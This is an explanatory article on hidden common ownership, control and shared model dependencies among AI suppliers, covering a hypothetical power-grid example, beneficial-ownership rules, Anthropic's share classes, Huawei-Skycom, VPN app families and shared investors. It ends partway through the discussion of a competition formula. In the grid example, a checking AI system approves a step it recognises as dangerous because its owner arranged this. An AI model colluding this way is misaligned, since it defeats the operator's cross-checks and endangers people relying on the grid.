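# Hidden common ownership and control among nominally independent AI developers

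## What makes AI developers independent of one another

AI developers are companies that build artificial intelligence models or the products that run on them. Most are legally separate, with their own names, directors and registered shareholders. Governments, utilities and other buyers often assume that legally separate developers are independent, and spread their orders over several of them. This does not protect a buyer from hidden common ownership or control, where one person or organisation owns several of the developers, or can tell them what to do, without the buyer knowing. A related problem can arise even without a common owner, because products from unconnected companies may run on the same underlying model. The stakes are highest in critical systems, meaning those whose failure or misuse could cause severe harm to many people, such as a power grid, a payment network or a military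 command system.

### Three suppliers to one power grid

Suppose a grid operator moves electricity around its network by opening and closing switches. A wrong step can overload a line, black out a city or put voltage on a cable that a repair crew is holding. The operator therefore buys three AI systems, one each from Suppliers A, B and C, and has them check one another's switching decisions. When one system proposes a step, the other two assess it, and the control room carries it out only if at least two of the three, including the proposer, approve. This rule protects against one faulty system but not against two that go wrong together.

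The suppliers are connected, although they appear unrelated on paper. One person funded both A and B and instructs all their registered shareholders, which are an investment company for A and a lawyer and a retired engineer for B. C has a different owner, who has never met that person, but it built its model by training B's model further on records from power grids.

The three systems are less independent than the operator thinks, because A and B can fail together, and so can B and C. Either pair is enough to carry a vote.

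### Owning, controlling, influencing and relying

The legal owner of shares is whoever holds them in their own name. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, distinguishes legal ownership from beneficial ownership. FATF's *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (March 2023) defines a company's beneficial owner as the human being who ultimately owns or controls it, regardless of whose name is in its records. A beneficial owner therefore cannot be another company. *Unmasking Control*, a guide for the International Monetary Fund by Berkhout and Fernando (2022), describes a nominee as someone who acts as a shareholder or director on another's instructions. The lawyer, the engineer and the investment company in the example are nominees, and the person who instructs them is the beneficial owner of both A and B.

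Control is the power to decide what a company does, through votes, appointments or contracts. A majority of the votes normally confers it, but FATF lists several other routes. Someone may control a company through a small holding of shares with extra votes, a right to appoint most of the senior managers, or a loan that the lender can convert into voting shares. Close family ties can also give someone control without a written agreement. A foundation is controlled by its board, although it has no owners.

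Material influence is the weaker power to affect a company's policy without being able to determine it. The term comes from UK merger law, which sets a lower threshold here than many other merger regimes, according to the law firm Willkie's *Government proposes reset of the UK's competition regime* (2026). Under the merger guidance of the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ability to influence policy is sufficient, even if it has not been used. One party can have material influence while another holds a controlling stake. When the CMA examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, it found evidence consistent with a high degree of influence, although Microsoft had no voting rights.

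The remaining terms describe links among several companies. Common ownership means that one investor holds stakes, usually minority stakes, in several competing companies. Common control means that one person or organisation can determine the decisions of several companies. A shared dependency is a supplier, model or service that several companies rely on, whoever owns them. The grid example combines common control (A and B) with a shared dependency (B and C), but any of these relations can occur alone. Each row below is a separate case, with no other links between the suppliers.

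| Case | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A lawyer holds all of B's shares on a client's instructions | Legal ownership by the lawyer | Beneficial ownership or control by the lawyer |
| Five people hold a fifth of C each, in a country that counts every holder of 20 per cent as a beneficial owner | Beneficial ownership by all five | Control by any one of them |
| A listed company with thousands of small shareholders owns all of C | Control by the listed company | A beneficial owner whom shareholdings would reveal |
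| A bank can withdraw C's loan if it dislikes C's strategy | Material influence over C | Ownership or control of C |
| A pension fund holds 3 per cent of A and 3 per cent of C | Common ownership | Common control, shared dependency |
| A foundation holds no shares but may appoint most of the managers at A and B | Common control | Common ownership, shared dependency |
| A and C rent computers from a cloud company that has no stake in either | Shared dependency | Common ownership, common control |

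Ownership forms are hard to rely on for listed companies. Where no beneficial owner can be found, FATF requires banks and other reporting firms to record a senior manager instead, but makes clear that this does not change who the beneficial owner is. The grid operator can therefore have a form with a name on it and still learn little about who makes the decisions.

### How a base model becomes a product

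B and C are linked by how companies make AI products. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan 2025), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides training into two phases. In pre-training, the developer uses a great deal of computing power to run large amounts of varied data through a model until it has general knowledge of many subjects. In fine-tuning, the developer then adapts the model to a narrower field or teaches it to behave in a certain way, typically with a smaller, more carefully chosen set of data and far less computing power. A base model is a trained model that developers fine-tune to make other models.

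In the example, B paid for the pre-training. C fine-tuned the resulting model on switching logs and incident reports, then built software that reads the grid's sensors and sends each proposed step to the model. The software shows the operator a verdict under C's logo and doesn't have to mention B.

If B's model is open, anyone can download its weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. C can then run the model on its own machines and keep operating if B goes out of business. If the model is closed, the public can't access the weights, but C can pay to send questions to a copy on B's servers. C then depends on those servers and would have to stop if B went out of business. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, makes the same distinction for banks in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related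 Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Open-weight models can reduce a bank's dependence on a particular provider because the bank can store them locally, according to the report, whereas closed models may tie users to the vendor's infrastructure.

Holding the weights does not make C fully independent of B, though. If B's model learned something false about transformers during pre-training, C's copy starts with the same mistake, and C could remove it only by fine-tuning on the right data.

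Suppliers can also be connected through parts of the supply chain other than models. The FSB counts five layers in the supply of generative AI: chips, computing infrastructure (mostly cloud services), training data, pre-trained models, and the applications that people use. It calls a company further back in a supplier's own supply chain an "nth-party" provider. B is thus both a direct supplier to the operator and an nth-party provider through C, where the operator's purchasing department has no reason to look.

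### Three ways a link can be hidden

A link counts as hidden here if the buyer cannot see it, and that does not always involve a lie.

The common owner of A and B hides the tie between them through nominees and through false or unfiled records. Company registers offer limited protection against this. FATF observes that some registers store the documents they receive without checking them, and that in many countries the information is not reliably up to date.

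Other links are lawfully confidential. Suppose C's licence for B's model contains an ordinary confidentiality clause and no rule requires either company to disclose the licence. Nobody has deceived the operator, but it would learn of the licence only by asking, and C might need B's permission to answer.

Or the facts may be public but scattered. B mentions C in a press release about new customers, one of C's engineers names the model in a conference talk, and neither remark reaches the people who run the grid. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, give an idea of how much information is scattered in this way. They started from 36 large model developers, searched Google month by month for public documents dating from November 2022 onwards, and used a language model to extract every relationship the documents described. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000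 documents and a network of about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 once they left out those that rarely appeared. Anyone could have read these documents, but a buyer had no practical way to see the whole network until somebody collected them.

The same project also shows the limits of collecting public documents. As Cen and colleagues point out, these documents omit private deals. They also give the most detail about the large developers where the search began, so the lack of a link between two small suppliers on the map is weak evidence that none exists. A patient analyst can piece together a link from scattered records, and a buyer with bargaining power can demand to see a confidential contract before signing. False records are harder to detect, and doing so will usually take an investigator who can compel people to produce documents.

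### What buyers expect from independence

The grid operator had several reasons for buying three systems, even though buying one would have cost less. The links between its suppliers weaken some of those reasons more than others.

One reason is that firms competing for customers have a motive to lower prices and improve their products, and a buyer with real alternatives can bargain. Corrigan reports that leaders in the US Department of Defense have complained that concentration among their contractors reduces the department's ability to negotiate favourable terms. If A and B answer to one person, that person can decide beforehand which will win the grid contract and at what price. C still has its own interests, although B may be able to put pressure on it through the fee for the model.

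Independent suppliers also provide backup. In July 2024 an outage at the security-software company CrowdStrike disabled computers at airports, hospitals and government agencies. Canadian regulators have since used the outage, which caused losses of about $5.4 billion, as a case study in dependence on few suppliers, Wealth Professional reported in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*. A second supplier protects the buyer only if it does not stop for the same reason as the first. Common ownership may do little to weaken this protection. If fire destroys one supplier's data centre, the other's keeps running even if both suppliers have the same owner. The need for backup does not justify using as many suppliers as possible, since the FSB warns that too many can leave an institution with infrastructure too complex to manage well.

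The operator also wants honest checks, and this is where its arrangement is weakest. A useful checker must be able to see an error and willing to report it. Under common control, B's system may recognise that A's proposed step is dangerous but approve it anyway, because the owner of both has arranged for it to do so. C is willing to expose B's mistakes, but its system may not detect them because the two share a model and the training behind it. Corrigan uses the phrase "digital monoculture" for an industry in which a few developers produce nearly identical technologies with similar vulnerabilities and blind spots. In both situations, the two systems are more likely to be wrong at once than the operator would estimate by multiplying their separate error rates.

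Whether A, B and C are independent therefore depends on what their independence is needed for. C has the weights on its own machines, so it is a fair backup for B, although it is a poor check on B.

### Who raises the concern

Competition authorities took up the subject early. The CMA launched a review of AI base models in May 2023, and in July 2024 it joined the European Commission and the two US antitrust agencies in a *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (2024). According to the law firm Linklaters, in *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, that work identified partnerships and investments by established technology companies in model developers as a key potential risk. These authorities want to know whether rivals still set their own prices and strategy. They have the tools to pursue the person behind A and B. C's use of B's model would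 interest them much less, unless the licence gave B a say in how C runs its business. Even where they do take an interest, their powers are limited, because merger law's test is control. *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* (Vaithyanathan, 2026) counts eight deals between leading AI developers and large technology companies that authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed since late 2023, nearly all of which fell outside merger law.

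Financial supervisors focus on what would happen if a supplier failed. They ask how critical a service is, how few companies provide it and how easily a bank could replace one with another. Who owns those companies is secondary. Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, told the G20's finance ministers in August 2026 that the financial sector's dependence on a handful of powerful technology providers could undermine confidence across the system, as Seers reported for Reuters. A financial supervisor looking at the grid would single out B, because two of the three systems depend on its model.

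Researchers who study the concentration of power see a problem when people cannot escape a decision. Cen and colleagues write that a developer that relies on another company for scarce inputs (computing, data or models) gives that company power over it. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, argues that people need to be able to understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change providers or obtain a review, and that having another product on the market is not enough. By that standard, even three truly separate suppliers might fall short if a town that lost electricity could not find out which system had approved the switching operation and had nobody to appeal to.

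## How one owner can control several companies without being named

The person behind Suppliers A and B in the grid example holds no shares in either company in their own name. Such a person can control a developer through a chain of several legal links. Each link is lawful and common in business and has its own paperwork, often in a different country. Anyone trying to find out who controls the developer has to trace the links one by one.

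### From a person to a company's decisions

Company A's shareholders elect its directors, and its managers answer to those directors. The only registered shareholder, the investment company, is a special-purpose vehicle, which is a company or fund that exists to hold one investment, often for investors it does not publicly name. The vehicle may have no staff. Its manager casts its votes, so whoever appoints that manager can control the votes while contributing little money, even when investors with no say supply nearly all of it.

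A holding company, whose business is to own other companies, may own the vehicle. It lets one owner run many firms through a single board. The owner can also put the holding company's shares into a trust. A trustee then legally owns the shares and votes them for the benefit of other people. But the founder of the trust may keep the right to replace the trustee at any time, which gives the trustee a reason to follow the founder's wishes.

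B's chain is shorter because its two nominees have privately agreed to vote as the owner instructs. A proxy has a similar effect without a nominee, since the shareholder keeps the shares and authorises someone else to vote them. The shareholder can normally withdraw a proxy, but can't withdraw an irrevocable one while it lasts. A company can also issue classes of shares with different voting rights, so that one share outvotes millions of others.

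Some records of these links are much easier to read than others. The table gives examples from the United Kingdom and Delaware, the US state where Anthropic and many other American companies are incorporated.

| Link | Where to find it in writing | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the developer | The company's register of shareholders | Anyone, for a private UK company; in Delaware, mainly the company and its shareholders |
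| Holding company | Its own register, and the list of subsidiaries in its accounts | Depends on the country; anyone, if the holding company is listed |
| Special-purpose vehicle | Its formation papers, and often a notice to the US securities regulator if it raises money from American investors | Anyone, but neither document has to name the investors |
| Nominee | A private agreement with the real owner | The two parties, their lawyers, and authorities that can demand it |
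| Trust | The trust deed | The trustees, some beneficiaries, and authorities that can demand it |
| Proxy | A signed authorisation | The shareholder, the proxy holder and the company; anyone, if a listed company files it |
| Share class | The company's charter or articles | Anyone, in both places |

Public documents mostly list the legal owner and the voting rules, while the records of who gives the instructions are private. A grid operator that looks up A might find only the name of the vehicle and the address of the agent who set it up, and need the manager's help to learn more. A register of beneficial owners might help, if the country keeps one and checks the entries.

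Tracing two suppliers to the same owner is harder than tracing one. The operator would have to follow A's chain up through the vehicle and B's through the nominee agreements until both reached the owner. If it stopped one step short on either chain, A and B would still look unrelated.

### How little money control can take

Suppose a person owns 51 per cent of a holding company, and the holding company owns 51 per cent of A. The person elects the holding company's board, which votes the holding company's shares in A and so elects A's board. Yet if both companies pay out all their profits, the person receives only 51 per cent of 51 per cent, or about 26 per cent, of what A earns. Adding a second holding company, with 51 per cent ownership at each of the three layers, reduces the person's share to about 13 per cent. Each added layer reduces the share of profits without ending the person's control,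 which depends only on having a majority at each layer.

Minority investors at each layer supply the rest of the money. If A is worth $1 billion, a direct 51 per cent stake costs $510 million. Through three layers of 51 per cent stakes, the same control costs about $133 million, assuming the holding companies have no debts or other assets.

A bare majority has limits. Company law or a company's charter may require a larger one for a merger or a change to the company's rules, and directors owe duties to the company that a majority shareholder cannot simply override. But a stake well below half can be enough for control if the remaining shares are spread among many people who seldom vote.

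A disclosure form that requires the names of everyone entitled to at least 25 per cent of the profits would identify the person with two layers but not with three, because each layer reduces the person's share. A form that requires the name of whoever holds the majority of votes at each layer would identify the person in either case.

The arrangement also changes the owner's incentives. Suppose the owner has a 13 per cent interest in A's profits but owns all of B through nominees, and both companies compete for a contract worth $10 million in profit. The owner gains about $1.3 million if A wins and the full $10 million if B wins. The owner therefore has a reason to make A bid badly, at the expense of A's other investors and of a buyer who believes it has received two competing offers.

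### Votes and money in Anthropic's listing

A company can separate voting power from financial stakes by issuing different classes of shares, without any layers of ownership. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave an unusually elaborate example when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq in October 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes, of which the public can buy only Class A. Lichtenberg (2026) explains how the classes fit together in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

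| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
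| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, according to Lichtenberg, who says a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 per cent of the company. On those figures, the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their holding. That would leave them with about 2 per cent of the company between them, but they would still have 50.1 per cent of the general vote, which issuing more shares cannot dilute.

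The founders cannot use that vote to take over the board, however, because the trust chooses most of the directors and the general vote elects only the rest. Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. Their power has no expiry date, but the founders' Class F share lapses once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

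Under the definition used earlier, who controls the company depends on the decision being made. The trust has more influence over the choice of directors who oversee the managers, while the founders can decide most shareholder votes. Delaware law normally requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a merger, so either group might be able to block one. A search for anyone with a quarter of the profits would not identify the trust or the founders.

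Class N shares, by contrast, give Amazon and Google a claim on profits but no general vote. When either company sells its shares to an unconnected buyer, they usually become Class A shares. The conversion would spread the public's 49.9 per cent over more shares and leave the founders' portion unchanged.

The last device is a pair of irrevocable proxies that give Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the votes of two charitable shareholders. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found them among the documents attached to the IPO application. A list of shareholders would show the two charities but not that someone else votes their shares.

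These arrangements and the people who hold power under them are now public, but the contracts were published only with the filing. Rijo counts 33 exhibits, including the two proxies, the agreements that govern the trust and the founders' company, and Anthropic's financing contracts. Large parts of the commercial agreements remain blacked out, which US rules allow for confidential information that a company considers immaterial. The document is a preliminary prospectus, so the terms could still change, and the US securities regulator does not vouch for the document's accuracy. A developer that stays private may never have to publish comparable documents.

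### Huawei and Skycom

Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, kept control of a business that it told banks it had sold. Skycom was a Hong Kong company that operated mainly in Iran, and in early 2007 a Huawei subsidiary owned all of it. That November the subsidiary transferred its shares to Canicula Holdings, which Huawei also controlled. This account comes from the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer. She accepted its statement of facts as accurate in September 2021, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against her if she kept to the terms.

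Prosecutors also alleged that Huawei lent Canicula the money to buy the shares, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Chairmen Linked To Entity Under Investigation For Defying Iran Sanctions*, which relayed Reuters reporting. If so, Canicula was not independent of Huawei and did not use its own money to buy the shares.

The transfer changed little at Skycom. Its directors were Huawei employees, and Meng sat on the board from February 2008 to April 2009. Its country manager worked for Huawei, its staff had huawei.com email addresses, and Huawei made all of Skycom's significant business decisions. In 2012 an internal document still listed Skycom among "other Huawei subsidiaries".

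In December 2012 and January 2013, Reuters and other news organisations reported on Huawei's connection to Skycom, including Meng's time on Skycom's board. Huawei replied that the relationship was a normal business partnership. The banks that handled Huawei's international payments then made inquiries, because US sanctions restricted business with Iran. In August 2013 Meng gave a presentation to an executive of one bank in Hong Kong. She called Skycom a partner and said that Huawei had once been a shareholder but had sold all its shares. That bank and the others kept Huawei as a customer.

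Meng's statement about the sale was misleading because of what it left out. Huawei's subsidiary had transferred the shares, so a bank that checked only whether the subsidiary was still on Skycom's register would have found nothing wrong. It would also have needed to check who controlled the buyer. The directors' names were another clue, because they had not changed as one would expect after a genuine sale.

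Internal records eventually gave much stronger evidence than the outward signs. *Huawei Hid Business Operation in Iran after Reuters Reported Links to CFO* (Stecklow and Dehghanpisheh, 2020) used Huawei and Skycom documents to show that Huawei effectively controlled Skycom, tried to hide the relationship and later moved Skycom's contracts to another Iranian company it controlled. On 24 November 2026, a New York jury convicted Huawei on 10 of 12 counts, including bank fraud and sanctions violations (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). The jury acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and conspiracy to obstruct justice. Huawei's lawyer said it would appeal (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*).

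Journalists knew roughly what the link was about five years after the share transfer. The verdict came 19 years after the transfer, which is longer than a buyer choosing a supplier can wait.

### Families of VPN apps

A virtual private network (VPN) app sends a phone's internet traffic through its provider's servers, where the provider may be able to observe it. A user who distrusts one provider can switch to another, but switching doesn't help if the same operator controls both.

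Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025), in *Hidden Links*, looked for such cases among VPN providers. They began with the 100 most downloaded VPN apps, removed those with providers in the United States, and picked out 13 providers that seemed deceptive and possibly related. They sorted ten of these into three families, whose apps had more than 700 million combined downloads on Google's app store. The other three had no apparent links. Because the researchers selected suspicious providers, their results do not show how common hidden families are among VPN companies.

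The researchers found useful leads in company filings. Ten of the 13 providers appeared in OpenCorporates, a database of business records from many countries, and the researchers found addresses in China for ten that supposedly operated from Singapore. Website registration records were little help because every provider had removed its details or used a service that masked them.

The first family consists of Innovative Connecting, Autumn Breeze and Lemon Clove, which present themselves as separate companies. Their apps contained nearly identical code and a file that referred to the apps of all three. Similar code alone is not proof, as Mixon-Baca and colleagues acknowledge, because one developer may copy another or two companies may unknowingly hire the same programmer. So they tested the connection more directly by extracting a password from one provider's app and trying it on the other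 providers' servers. The password worked, which showed that the three shared infrastructure as well as code.

The researchers had different evidence for the other families. Apps in the second family connected to the same set of server addresses. The two providers in the third used the same custom method of sending traffic, and their apps contained files with strange names that the researchers could not find anywhere else. One provider, Fast Potato, had no business filings in OpenCorporates, so a search of company records alone would have missed it.

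The shared passwords were also a security flaw. In the first two families, anyone who extracted them from an app could decrypt user traffic sent over one of the connection methods it offered. A user who switched to a sister app would be exposed to the same kind of attack. The operators had separated the companies on paper but shared much of the technology between them, and the researchers suggest they did so because maintaining one product is cheaper than maintaining several.

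An owner of several AI suppliers could save money by running one model behind all of them, but this would leave technical traces that an outsider could find. An owner who paid for separate models and servers would be harder to detect.

Sharing an owner is not deceptive in itself. Mixon-Baca and colleagues give the example of Kape Technologies, which runs both ExpressVPN and Private Internet Access and discloses this on its website. Its customers can consider the connection before choosing a second provider.

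### The OpenAI Startup Fund

In late 2021 OpenAI launched a fund to invest in other AI companies. By May 2023 it reported $175 million in commitments, and its investments included Harvey, which makes a tool for lawyers, and Descript, which makes video-editing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called it a "corporate venture fund", which would lead most people to assume OpenAI owned it. Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported, citing federal securities filings, that Altman was the legal owner.

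Funds of this kind have a general partner, who runs them, and limited partners, who put in money. Microsoft was one of the limited partners here. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Altman raised the money and made investment decisions. His position was therefore more than a formality, even if he stood to gain nothing from it.

OpenAI told Axios that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the easiest way to start quickly, given the company's structure, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. It also said that Altman had made no personal investment in the fund and had no financial interest in it. A filing of 29 March 2024 ended his ownership and control. Quartz reported that Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since its launch, took over its management.

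It is less clear what the board knew. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 before he returned, alleged the following May that he had claimed to have no financial interest in the company without telling the board he owned the fund (Fortune, 2024). Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* describes a deposition from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The witness testified that entrepreneurs and investors at a gathering asked Adam D'Angelo, another director, about possible conflicts of interest, and that the board learned who owned the fund only when he followed this up. The article does not name the witness, so it adds limited support to Toner's account.

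Altman testified in May 2026 that he had never received money from the fund, and that he held the general partner's post temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares and appointing anyone else would have had tax drawbacks (Lopatto, 2026). The judge dismissed Musk's claims, but these concerned OpenAI's shift towards making money, so the dismissal does not settle what the directors knew about the fund.

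Public filings showed that Altman legally owned the fund, and this is not in dispute. He had no financial stake in it and so did not profit, but it is unclear who could have directed the fund if he and OpenAI had permanently split. Axios asked whether any contract would have stopped him from keeping the fund after his dismissal and got no answer. Running the fund is also not the same as controlling the companies it invested in, which would depend on the voting rights or board seats that came with each investment.

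### Leading developers and smaller suppliers

None of these cases involves one concealed controller behind two leading AI developers. Huawei concealed its control of a business in Iran, the VPN providers sold a different kind of product, and OpenAI's fund invested in startups. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that no such controller exists, because a successfully concealed one would not be publicly known.

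Secretly controlling two leading AI developers would probably be difficult. These companies raise billions of dollars from investors who have good reason to check who controls the votes, and a stock market listing like Anthropic's makes much of the remaining paperwork public. A secret controller would also need directors and senior staff at both companies to follow instructions for years without explaining why.

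A small supplier faces far less scrutiny. It can fine-tune someone else's model, sell the result to a few utilities and never need an outside investor. A lawyer and a retired engineer could plausibly be listed as its owners for a long time before a customer asked where their money came from.

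## How far leading AI developers share investors, and what that changes

It is common for investors to openly own small stakes in two leading AI developers, though secretly controlling both would be difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers while raising money from many of the same investors. Some of their largest shareholders also sell their own AI models.

### About 90 investors in both companies

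In June 2026 WIRED compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's investors using PitchBook, a commercial database of private investments. According to NDTV, it found that roughly 90 had backed both companies, or almost 42 per cent of OpenAI's investors and almost a third of Anthropic's. A New York Times article from September, reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Silicon Valley's big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), counts at least 95 shared investors, out of roughly 230 in OpenAI and 300 in Anthropic. The proportions are nearly the same as in June, but this is weak confirmation because both counts come from PitchBook and would share any error in it.

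The counts also give every investor equal weight, although some of those listed bought their shares second-hand from employees or early backers and may own very little. Others may have sold their shares since. The database can also omit anyone who invested through a special-purpose vehicle. In 2024 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures pooled money from many small investors into a $750 million vehicle to buy Anthropic shares, and Thrive Capital set up a similar one for OpenAI. Someone who invested in both vehicles would be a common owner of the two developers but might not appear on either list.

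Even so, the overlap reflects a change in how investors behave. Venture capital firms used to back only one company in each new field, since funding its direct competitor looked like a conflict of interest. Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) attributes the change to the developers' immense need for capital. Sequoia Capital first invested in OpenAI in 2021 and was preparing to join an Anthropic round of more than $20 billion. Sound Ventures, one of the first firms to back both companies, asked their chief executives for permission, according to the Times article.

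Venture firms used to have more say in each company they backed. Accel owned 11.4 per cent of Facebook when it went public, and Benchmark owned 11 per cent of Uber when it did, and each firm had a partner on the board. Facebook had raised only $2.4 billion before its IPO, whereas Anthropic has raised more than $130 billion and OpenAI more than $180 billion. Few venture firms can buy a tenth of a company that needs so much money. Most of the 95 investors therefore probably have little influence over either developer, and the few very large shareholders matter more.

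### The largest stakes

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. Its preliminary filing had projected that Amazon would own 14.7 per cent of the company and Google 13.7 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final prospectus put the stakes at 14.6 and 13.4 per cent, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Google's projected stake fell more than Amazon's because Google had agreed to buy a fixed $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing. That sum bought 120 million shares at $83, rather than the roughly 135 million it would have bought at the $74 assumed in the preliminary filing.

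OpenAI is still private, so its ownership figures are rougher. Siegler, in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, estimated them from funding announcements and investors' disclosures. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had disclosed its expected stake. Microsoft owned 27 per cent before OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and Siegler reduced this figure to allow for the new shares.

| Investor | Share of Anthropic after its listing | Estimated share of OpenAI |
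|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6% | 1.8%, rising to about 6% if it invests all it has promised |
| Google | 13.4% | None |
| Microsoft | 0.09%, from the private sale | About 23% |
| Nvidia | 0.91%, from the private sale | About 4% |
| SoftBank | None | About 13%, once it has paid in full |

The figures for Microsoft and Nvidia in Anthropic come from *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which is based on the final prospectus. They are well below Siegler's earlier estimates of 1.3 and 2.6 per cent, which treated $5 billion from Microsoft and $10 billion from Nvidia as already invested, at a time when Anthropic's valuation was far lower. Cape Fear Advisors think Nvidia's $10 billion purchase at the listing may have been the same investment, made later and at a higher price. Unlike Siegler, the Times article counts Google among the investors in both developers. The table follows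 Siegler because the article gives no size for an OpenAI stake.

Google has a financial interest in a third developer through its stake in SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. SpaceX announced in January 2015 that Google and the fund manager Fidelity had together invested $1 billion for just under 10 per cent of the company. SpaceX has issued many more shares since then, so Google's percentage stake is probably smaller now.

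A count of venture investors leaves out large asset managers, which are another source of shared ownership. BlackRock and Vanguard run funds that follow stock-market indices, and they are among the biggest shareholders of Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. As Anthropic joins those indices, the funds will buy its shares too.

### Amazon's 12 per cent cap

Amazon can hold 14.6 per cent of Anthropic despite the 12 per cent cap on its stake that Rijo found in the contracts Anthropic published in October, because the cap restricts only one way of acquiring shares. Amazon has made ordinary investments in Anthropic and has also lent it money through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Lichtenberg explains that the notes can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 per cent. The rule does not require Amazon to sell shares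 it obtained in other ways.

This is only part of the answer, because some of the notes did convert at the listing. Amazon received about 293 million shares for them, on top of roughly 1.64 billion from its other investments. The 1.64 billion alone made up 12.4 per cent of the 13.22 billion shares outstanding after the listing, so if the cap were measured against that total, none of the notes could have converted.

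The most likely explanation is that the contract's 12 per cent cap applies to a larger total, which includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those due to employees. Cape Fear Advisors count 18.14 billion shares when they include all such shares in the prospectus. Without the shares Amazon would get by converting its remaining notes, the total is about 16.59 billion. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 11.7 per cent of that, just under the cap.

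Converting the remaining notes would give Amazon another 1.55 billion shares and raise its stake to 23.6 per cent. The notes can convert at the end of any quarter in which there is room under the cap, and Anthropic must repay in cash any that have not converted when they fall due. Amazon has good reason to prefer shares, because the conversion prices are about $2.09 and $5.05 a share, a small fraction of the listing price, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The notes already rise and fall in value with Anthropic's shares, so Amazon's financial interest in the company is closer to 23.6 per cent than to 14.6 per cent.

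Google's limit is 14.99 per cent, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors also found that Amazon's and Google's stakes are harder to notice in Anthropic's prospectus than their size would suggest. A prospectus normally has one section on principal shareholders and another on dealings with related parties. Anthropic defines both groups by voting shares, so neither section covers Amazon and Google, which hold non-voting Class N shares. A reader has to find the two largest outside investors elsewhere in a document of more than 300 pages.

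Investors' own filings do not always name the companies they have invested in. Cape Fear Advisors compared the prospectus with what Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US securities regulator during 2026. Both sides named each other in only four of 18 relationships. Alphabet's filings refer to large gains on "a private company" without naming it. As far as is known, none of this breaks a rule, but it means that even a publicly disclosed stake worth $147 billion can take some work to find.

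### A measure of shared ownership

Economists have a formula for how much such stakes might weaken competition. It starts with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. The HHI is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800.

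The HHI treats every firm as fully separate. O'Brien and Salop (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, set out a modified version, the MHHI, that allows for shared owners:

MHHI = HHI + Σ_j Σ_{k≠j} s_j s_k × (Σ_i g_ij b_ik) / (Σ_i g_ij b_ij)

Here s_j and s_k are the market shares of firms j and k, b_ik is investor i's share of firm k's profits, and g_ij is the weight that firm j's managers give to investor i's wishes. The formula counts each pair of firms twice, once from each firm's side.

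The fraction measures how much weight firm j's managers give to firm k's profits. This interpretation assumes that managers try to please their shareholders, and that a shareholder who also owns part of a rival wants the rival to do well too. The top of the fraction is how much firm j's shareholders, weighted by their influence, gain from firm k's profits, and the bottom is how much they gain from firm j's own. A result of 0 means that j's managers ignore k's profits, and 1 means that they value a dollar earned by k as highly as a dollar earned by j.

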